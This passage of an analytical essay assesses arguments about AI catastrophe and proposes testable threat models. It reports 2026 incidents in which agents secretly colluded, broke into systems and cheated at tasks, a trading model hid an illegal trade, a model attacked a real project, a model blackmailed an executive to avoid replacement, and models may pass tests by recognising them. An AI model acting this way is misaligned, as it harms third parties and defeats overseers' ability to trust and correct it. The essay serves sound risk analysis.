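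Thorstad would benefit from more money but also cares about other people and the law, and so has reason not to rob a bank. An AI system might likewise have other values that outweigh the benefits of power. The third claim holds only if the system's values are badly wrong. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong in small ways. For example, one simple agent that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But no known failure comes close to the scale the claim requires, and many involve very simple systems.

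Thorstad also argues that language models understand human instructions too well to misread them disastrously. He tested GPT-4o with a well-known thought experiment in which a machine cures cancer as fast as possible by giving everyone tumors to experiment on. When he asked whether it would do this, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The distinction between the three claims is useful, and Turner's theorems don't show that one leads to another. Shuffling rewards among four states shows how often staying on is best, but not how much harm a machine would accept to stay on.

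However, Thorstad's third claim may be stronger than the argument requires. The claim is that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, while Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems would. If companies run millions of agents, most of them could have the scruples of a normal person and the danger would remain. The GPT-4o test is also weak evidence, because a system may answer a moral question one way and act differently when it has a task to finish.

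### Two researchers who stopped worrying

Turner changed his mind about arguments. David Dalrymple and Adrià Garriga-Alonso changed theirs mainly because AI systems behaved better than they had expected.

Until recently, Dalrymple directed a British government research program that treated advanced AI "kind of like uranium", to be kept in a container while useful products with proofs of safety were extracted from it. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. By the middle of the year his estimate was below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022, he said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

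Dalrymple had become more worried after AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself. It showed that a machine could become extremely capable without learning anything from people, including their values. Language models, by contrast, are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Dalrymple had been asking each new model questions meant to test its wisdom. For years the answers disappointed him, and he considered OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 began to answer well.

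His explanation is that models have something like a single internal scale from good to evil. Training on human writing starts them slightly on the good side, and training on written principles moves them further toward good. Training to satisfy automatic checkers pushes them the other way, because they learn to game the checker. He also thinks the market favors well-behaved models, since badly behaved ones don't sell.

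The revision was probably hard for Dalrymple to make, since his previous work assumed that nobody could trust such systems. He also reports unfavorable results from his test, and judged two later versions of Claude to be steps backward. But his evidence is hard for anyone else to check. He calls it "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence", and recommends that people talk to the models themselves. A model that has learned what sounds wise to a thoughtful questioner would pass this test even if it was not wise.

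Dalrymple's number also depends on what he counts as doom. He considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable", and not necessarily bad. Carlsmith's argument treats the disempowerment of humanity as the catastrophe, so the two men are estimating the probability of different things. The risks in Dalrymple's remaining 5% include an engineered disease, a military first strike, a war between two violent coalitions of AIs, and the possibility that he is wrong about wisdom.

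Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025, because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. His case rests on observations that other people can check more easily:

- In a well-known experiment, a model acting as a trader made an illegal trade and hid it. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had guessed that its managers wanted this, since clear instructions against such behavior cut it to nearly zero.
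- Researchers who trained a model against a lie detector reduced its lies from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to fool the detector.
- Models cheated in training less than he had expected, and usually admitted it when someone asked.
- Their written reasoning was mostly honest, and he knew of no case in which it contained a real plan to take over the world.

He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it. He expects that no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to seize power at once, because progress has been smooth and each model costs so much to build.

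Other researchers disputed the view that models are honest. One asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and got invented ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. Garriga-Alonso attributed this to unreliability, but called it "a bit of an update". Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when the instructions asked it to report the problem instead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clear instructions prevent cheating.

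Most people in the field did not follow the two men. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. But people who have quit the field, as Garriga-Alonso did, are less likely to attend such a meeting.

### Is good behavior evidence?

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares don't accept that we can learn much about superhuman models from today's. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared training with evolution, which gave people a taste for food that helped their ancestors survive. For a long time, eating what tasted good was also healthy, until technology let people make food that satisfied the taste without the benefit. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to diverge from what its developers wanted in the same way, once AI has many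 more options.

Some people who are more hopeful agree that the hardest part is untested. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger said overseeing systems smarter than people was the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said that simple oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that many things would start to break down with very superhuman models.

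This reply can protect the theory from any good news, because bad behavior by models is taken to confirm the danger, while good behavior is taken to mean that they are not yet capable enough to show it. Under Bayes' rule, pessimists can't count bad behavior as evidence for their theory unless they would have counted good behavior as evidence against it. Suppose the pessimists' theory gave a 60% chance of serious misbehavior by AI agents by 2026, and the optimists' theory gave 30%. Serious misbehavior would then double the odds in favor of the pessimists' theory. No serious misbehavior would have had a probability of 40% on the pessimists' theory and 70% on the optimists', so it should have cut those odds by more than 40%.

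Soares could consistently say that both kinds of evidence are weak. But his estimate would then depend on analogies, such as the one with evolution, until superhuman systems exist, and by then it may be too late to correct a mistake.

### The break-ins of 2026

About a thousand AI agents secretly worked together to get internet access they were not supposed to have, then hacked another organization to cheat at their task. Others broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and into outside websites in May and June. *So where's this AI thing going*, an essay by a safety researcher, says that the agents did little damage and failed to hide what they had done, and that people in the field had expected something like this. An expectation reported afterwards is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but the general worry was on record long before.

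The incidents do not refute Turner's 2024 claim, because it excluded systems trained to act as agents. He had also warned about long training of that kind when someone asked, so the exclusion was not added after the break-ins to rescue the claim. But the leading companies now train their models heavily to carry out long tasks, so his reassurance, even if correct, applies to a kind of system that is no longer at the frontier.

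The break-ins also do not show scheming in the full sense, because the agents were cutting corners on tasks that people had given them, which does not require a hidden long-term goal. The break-ins are closer to Thorstad's second claim, since the agents sought access that was useful for their task, but the scale was far smaller than in his third claim.

Anthropic's models also entered real systems during security tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and that the models discounted signs that the targets were real. Anthropic called this reckless but found no attempt at concealment in those cases. Dalrymple thinks Claude has learned that tests are games from one of Anthropic's training methods, which involves telling a model that breaking the rules is acceptable in certain exercises.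 These incidents fit his theory quite well.

A finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is harder for the optimists to explain. During one of its tests, a model attacked a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary, this information should have made attacks less frequent.

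The result also weakens Thorstad's appeal to GPT-4o's good answers, since the tested model could give the right answer and still do the wrong thing. It also counts somewhat against Garriga-Alonso's explanation that misbehavior comes from misunderstanding what people want, which clear instructions would fix. The institute gave the model a fact rather than an instruction, so it did not quite test that explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less often, as he would expect, but their outputs also described the situation as a test more often, so they may have behaved better for that reason.

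*Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), a Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode with the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, is skeptical of the whole subject. It blames the incidents on the companies' poor management of their systems and warns that stories about all-powerful AI distract from the harm AI already does. Bad management explains how the agents got the chance to break in but not why they took it, and a company that relies on perfect management to keep its agents harmless also has a problem with the agents.

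### Turner's second warning

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes fighting the company's AI deal with the Pentagon from the inside, objecting that it lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In September he wrote in *The Guardian* that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three. On October 23, at a summit in Delhi, he gave the same figure for AI killing humanity within ten years and asked the leading companies to slow their largest training runs (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026).

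Turner seems to have revised his view of AI risk upward. In September 2024 he wrote that he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical problem of alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from people misusing AI. He later said in Delhi that AI could kill humanity without anyone telling it to.

Turner's reasons for this, as EconoTimes gives them, are that researchers may be unable to predict what emerges from very large training runs or to keep increasingly autonomous systems in line with human intentions. He does not return to the counting argument in either. He opened the Delhi talk with the summer's break-ins, and has also warned that armed forces are giving AI control of weapons, so a misaligned system would need less ability to take over. His 2024 memo had already listed autonomous agents with large projects, competitive pressure and government misuse among the dangers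 he took seriously. He could therefore have kept every criticism he made in 2024 and become more worried because developers then built the kind of system he had excluded.

Other insiders also give high estimates. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher puts the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years. Dalrymple gave his figure of less than 5% in the middle of the year, before companies had disclosed many of the incidents, and Garriga-Alonso made his case before any of them. Both had described what they were seeing in models clearly enough that the break-ins are at least weak evidence against their views.

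Turner's new estimate of one in three is harder to test than his rejection of the counting argument, for which he gave reasons anyone could check. He calls the estimate an intuitive judgment based on his experience, not the result of a formal model. Critics therefore have no particular step to dispute, and his supporters don't know what evidence should lead them to lower it.

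## How could AI threat models be kept correctable?

A threat model is easier to correct than an intuitive estimate like Turner's if it lists its steps and, for each one, the evidence that would make the danger look larger or smaller. A few researchers and companies have started to write threat models this way. Experimenters have also tested one AI threat model by measuring how much chatbots helped novices in a laboratory.

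### Premises with something to lose

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduced the case for expecting a catastrophe to three premises:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, they will probably take control of the future.

Grace then listed gaps in the support for these premises and, for many of the gaps, described what the world might look like if they mattered. One gap is that the pressures pushing AI systems toward pursuing goals might be too weak to make the systems dangerous. In that case, most demand would be for programs that turn an input into an output, as image generators do, and training would never produce an agent unexpectedly.

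We can now compare some of these descriptions with what happened. The leading companies train their models heavily to carry out long tasks by themselves, so demand has not gone the way that would have made this gap important. Grace also imagined AI systems that work hard to make Walmart profitable but "rarely do anything shocking". The break-ins of 2026 fit this description only in part, because the agents were trying to finish tasks that people had given them but did something shocking. Grace also wrote that if training works, AI systems will care about what people care about, as far as anyone can tell. We can't use this description to tell which side is right, because a scheming system would give the same impression.

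Grace attached no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score the list. It still improved on most statements of the argument, because it gave readers things to look for. The table applies the same idea to a narrower scenario, in which someone without training uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon.

| Premise | What would raise its probability | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots can give novices correct technical advice | Novices with chatbots answer questions that normally require an expert | Models keep making mistakes that only an expert would notice |
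| 2. The advice is enough for novices to succeed in a laboratory | Novices with chatbots complete the work more often than novices with a search engine | Both groups succeed equally often in a large trial |
| 3. Somebody who wants to cause mass death tries it | Companies or police discover serious attempts | Years of careful monitoring turn up only idle questions |
| 4. Neither the model's safeguards nor controls on materials stop that person | Hired testers keep getting past them | Hired testers keep failing |

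### Can a chatbot make up for missing training?

Researchers have studied the first two premises most. In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research institute, reported on an exercise in which small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a chatbot. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. But there were few teams, the chatbots dated from 2023, and nobody had to carry out a plan.

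Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also writing for RAND, were more worried in 2025. Earlier assessments had assumed that would-be attackers need tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people usually learn from one another. Brent and McKelvey thought this barrier was exaggerated, and reported that models available in late 2024 could give accurate guidance on difficult laboratory work. This finding supports the first premise, but they did not test the second, because they did not put a novice in a laboratory.

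Later evidence for the first premise is strong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured *uplift*, or how much using an AI system improves people's performance. On biology problems solved at a computer, novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The chatbots often did better alone than with a novice using them.

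In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the second premise. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

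| Result | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew human cells successfully, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| What experts and superforecasters had predicted for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

Hong and colleagues had chosen the first row as their main result in advance, and it showed no benefit from chatbots. But the group with chatbots was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

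Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial doesn't prove that chatbots don't help. The observed result is only about 2.6 times as probable if chatbots make no difference as it is if they double the chance of success, when each hypothesis is given the underlying success rate that best fits the result. Someone who started at even odds between the two hypotheses should now give "no difference" a 72% chance. The imaginary test of the power grid in the first section had a likelihood ratio of 14, compared with 2.6 here.

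The trial made success easier than it would be in reality, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the work was simpler. But 40% of the chatbot group never showed the chatbot a picture of their work, and a more skillful user might have got more help. Models have also improved since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

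The evidence on tacit knowledge was mixed. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without chatbots managed it, which supports Brent and McKelvey. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn things by watching somebody do the work that they don't learn from a chatbot's written answers.

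An advocate who had written down the two premises before these studies should therefore now consider the first more likely than it seemed in 2024, and the second somewhat less likely for the models of mid-2025. For later models, the second premise remains an open question. Combining the two into a single judgment about "AI and bioweapons" would lose most of what the experiments found.

### Thresholds that trigger precautions

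AI companies use threat models to set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which they promise to take stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High could make existing dangers significantly worse and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of danger and also needs adequate safeguards during development.

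Evidence can correct a threshold only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give novices "meaningful" help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021, but the framework gives no figure for "meaningful". The internet-only group in Boston was a reasonable stand-in for someone with 2021 tools, so the trial measured almost exactly what the threshold describes. Yet readers who accepted the estimate of 1.4 could still disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold. If OpenAI had named a figure beforehand, such as a doubling of the success rate, a larger trial could settle the matter.

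The Critical threshold in cybersecurity is more concrete. One way to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached this level. OpenAI introduced stricter security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. In further testing, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

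OpenAI thus acted on a possibility more than three weeks before it stated a belief. The effect of the threshold itself is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that summer's slowdown in training to both the evidence about Astra and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The break-in would probably have forced a pause even without a framework.

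OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the evaluation and decided when its safeguards were good enough. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced new controls together with the finding and continued the work that met them. That may have been a sensible reading of the rule, but nobody outside the company had the power to reject it.

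### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers, and OpenAI listed persuasion as one of them, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts by itself. The April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- plausible: somebody can identify a causal path to severe harm
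- measurable: tests can follow how close models are to causing it
- severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- net new: people could not have done it with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse.

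This was a full retirement, since OpenAI stopped using the scenario to decide on releases and said so. The company changed which harms its framework covers, but it did not revise the probability of this one or say that models had turned out to be less persuasive than it had feared. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, cite research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. That use of persuasion is benign, but it is evidence that chatbots can persuade.

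An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon, so rules for users were a reasonable way to deal with it. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, replied that persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. The most worrying point came from Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting close to them. No public evidence shows that this was OpenAI's motive, but OpenAI can't easily rebut the suspicion because it named no finding as its reason.

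The criteria also don't fully explain the decision. OpenAI created a second list, of research categories, for dangers that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and put nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself on it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that persuasion was left off this list too. The objection is sound, because dangers on the second list had normally failed the five criteria as well, so failing them cannot by itself be a reason for leaving persuasion off both lists.

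The fifth criterion favors sudden harms over slow ones. If propaganda weakened a country's elections over ten years, voters might feel no harm on any one day, and somebody could always argue that the damage was reversible. Bales's scenario of many small harms that compound would have the same problem. A company may reasonably concentrate on sudden disasters, but then its list can't be used to judge how dangerous slow ones are.

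OpenAI also named no observation that would bring persuasion back. It returned because of new rules in California and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit those rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes interference in elections, among four kinds of risk. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But it calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no levels for it, while the sections on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each define three. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release suits this risk better than tests before release.

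The law therefore changed what OpenAI has to list, but not its view of the danger. Other companies have gone further, including Microsoft, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further, but in the announcement it discussed monitoring, alignment and security and did not mention persuasion.

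### Review dates, outside evaluators and scores

The Preparedness Framework promises only "periodic" reviews of what it tracks. The newer document commits OpenAI to reviewing it at least every 12 months and publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. A fixed date should make revision easier, as it did for the climate modelers.

However, OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026 and judged Astra to be Critical on September 1, about seven months later. A yearly review could have missed the whole change. Events therefore need to trigger reviews between the scheduled ones, and OpenAI's document does allow incidents and new capabilities to do so.

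Outside evaluators have had the clearest effect so far. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, moved the forecasts behind *AI 2027* within days. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four groups, including METR. The pilot program appears much more restrictive than the pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups and was glad the work was happening at all, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

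Publicly scoring forecasts reveals mistakes that nobody would volunteer. The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions, and a companion study to the laboratory trial recorded forecasts beforehand. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests. In the laboratory trial, they overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much chatbots would help them. Threat models often use written test scores as a substitute for laboratory results, so it is useful to know that forecasters have erred in opposite directions on the two.

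### What is a passed test worth?

All these practices depend on the assumption that an AI system's behavior in tests indicates how it will behave outside them. *Evaluation awareness*, a system's recognition that it is being tested, weakens that assumption, because a dangerous system might behave well only when it recognizes a test.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and suppose safe models pass their test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the risk to

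0.2 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

If dangerous models often recognize the test, and pass 80% of the time, the same result lowers the risk only to

0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

| How often dangerous models pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

Failures lose value too, because more of them come from safe models that stumbled. In the last row, the test tells evaluators nothing.

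More tests help only if a model that recognizes one might not recognize the next. If the results were independent, ten passes would lower the risk to about 4%, even if dangerous models passed each test 80% of the time. But a model that can recognize one laboratory's tests can probably recognize most of them, so passes after the first add little evidence.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and, as a trap, a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took that chance in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra could not tell the trap from ordinary work, but if it could, the result is much closer to the second row of the table than to the first. The same doubt applies to the better behavior of newer Claude models in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

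The Preparedness Framework lists deliberate underperformance on tests as a research category, and proposes assuming that a model has the highest ability it might be hiding. This approach works for abilities but less well for intentions, because a company that assumed the worst about its models' intentions could never release any of them. Researchers could also estimate how often dangerous models pass a test by training some models to misbehave and counting how many pass. Models trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than ones that went wrong by themselves, so the estimate would be rough, but still better than having none.

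### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Companies test their strongest models before anybody else can use them. Outsiders learned of Astra's abilities weeks before its release because OpenAI chose to publish them. Independent studies tend to describe models that the companies have already replaced. The laboratory trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. An advocate who says that "the models inside the companies are far worse" may be right, but readers can't check it. They also can't check whether a skeptic's reassurance based on public models applies to the unreleased ones. Either claim becomes easier to correct if the person making it says which model it is about and what result on that model would change it.

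Vivid demonstrations raise a different problem. In an exercise at Anthropic, a model in a fictional company learned that it was about to be replaced and tried to blackmail the executive responsible. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

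The blackmail happened, whatever the purpose of the demonstration, and it disproves the claim that a model would never do such a thing. But it is poor evidence of how often models would do it elsewhere. If researchers keep adjusting a story until a model behaves badly, they may well succeed whether the tendency is common or rare, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1. Sagan's hundred-megaton war was also a striking result that depended on assumptions chosen for that case alone. Researchers could make their demonstrations more informative by publishing how many versions they tried and how the model behaved in each.

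People inside AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, so it matters whether they feel free to talk about it. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which the company called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

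The three dispute this. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. Korbak says OpenAI gave the way Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason, aloud but not in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

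Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since OpenAI has published no evidence and the three are describing their own conduct. A company has to be able to enforce rules about sensitive information, particularly about a model that can break into computers. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, because they don't know what the three did wrong.

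In the letter, the three also expressed a worry that could later be checked, that OpenAI would use their firing to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed METR as one of its four assessors, which counts against the first worry. The narrow terms are consistent with the second, though OpenAI could have had other reasons for them.

### Lowering the estimate and keeping the precaution

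Advocates often defend an estimate because they want to keep the precaution that depends on it, but a precaution can still be worth keeping after the estimate falls. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. If that chance is 1%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $500 million a year. If new evidence makes the disaster ten times less likely, the safeguard prevents $50 million a year, which is still five times its cost. It would cost more than the expected loss it prevents only if the yearly chance of disaster were below 0.02%.

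An advocate who publishes that break-even point can lower the estimate from 1% to 0.1% without giving anything up. Critics also learn how strong their evidence must be to justify dropping the precaution. Berg's group might have had an easier time if the 1976 rules had listed which findings about laboratory bacteria would justify relaxing them.

Weaker safeguards also don't necessarily mean lower risk. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The danger would be no smaller, but OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less of it because the competitor's model would already be available.

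Some people think that asking for testable premises is dangerous. They argue that evidence about a new catastrophe may arrive only with the catastrophe, and that demanding proof favors whoever wants to go ahead. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, conceding in a footnote to its framework that reducing "the risk of harms that have never been realized" may take significant safeguards. The critique on LessWrong goes further and calls it "doomed" to defend only against moves that somebody can describe in detail, especially when the threat is an AI that can copy itself.

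People can state what would change their estimate of a danger and still act before it changes. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out a danger, before it believed the danger was there. Berg's colleagues deferred their experiments because of a possible danger and said what they needed to find out. Both groups took precautions early and let the evidence determine how long to keep them.

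A list of a threat model's premises covers only the routes to catastrophe that somebody has thought of, and a system more capable than its designers might find another. Companies can keep some protection that does not depend on any one scenario, such as isolating models from the internet during training. OpenAI's first framework also included a process for finding "unknown unknowns". But general protection needs a limit, or advocates could use unknown dangers to justify any measure, however expensive or slow, and no experiment could count against their case. A company could set that limit by budgeting a fixed amount of money or delay for dangers nobody has described, with a date for deciding whether to renew the budget.

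Some premises may stay untestable for as long as testing them would be useful. Soares doubts that today's models reveal much about superhuman ones, but he could still list which earlier steps he expects to see, and by when. If he expects none, he could say so, and readers would know to judge his estimate on the argument alone.
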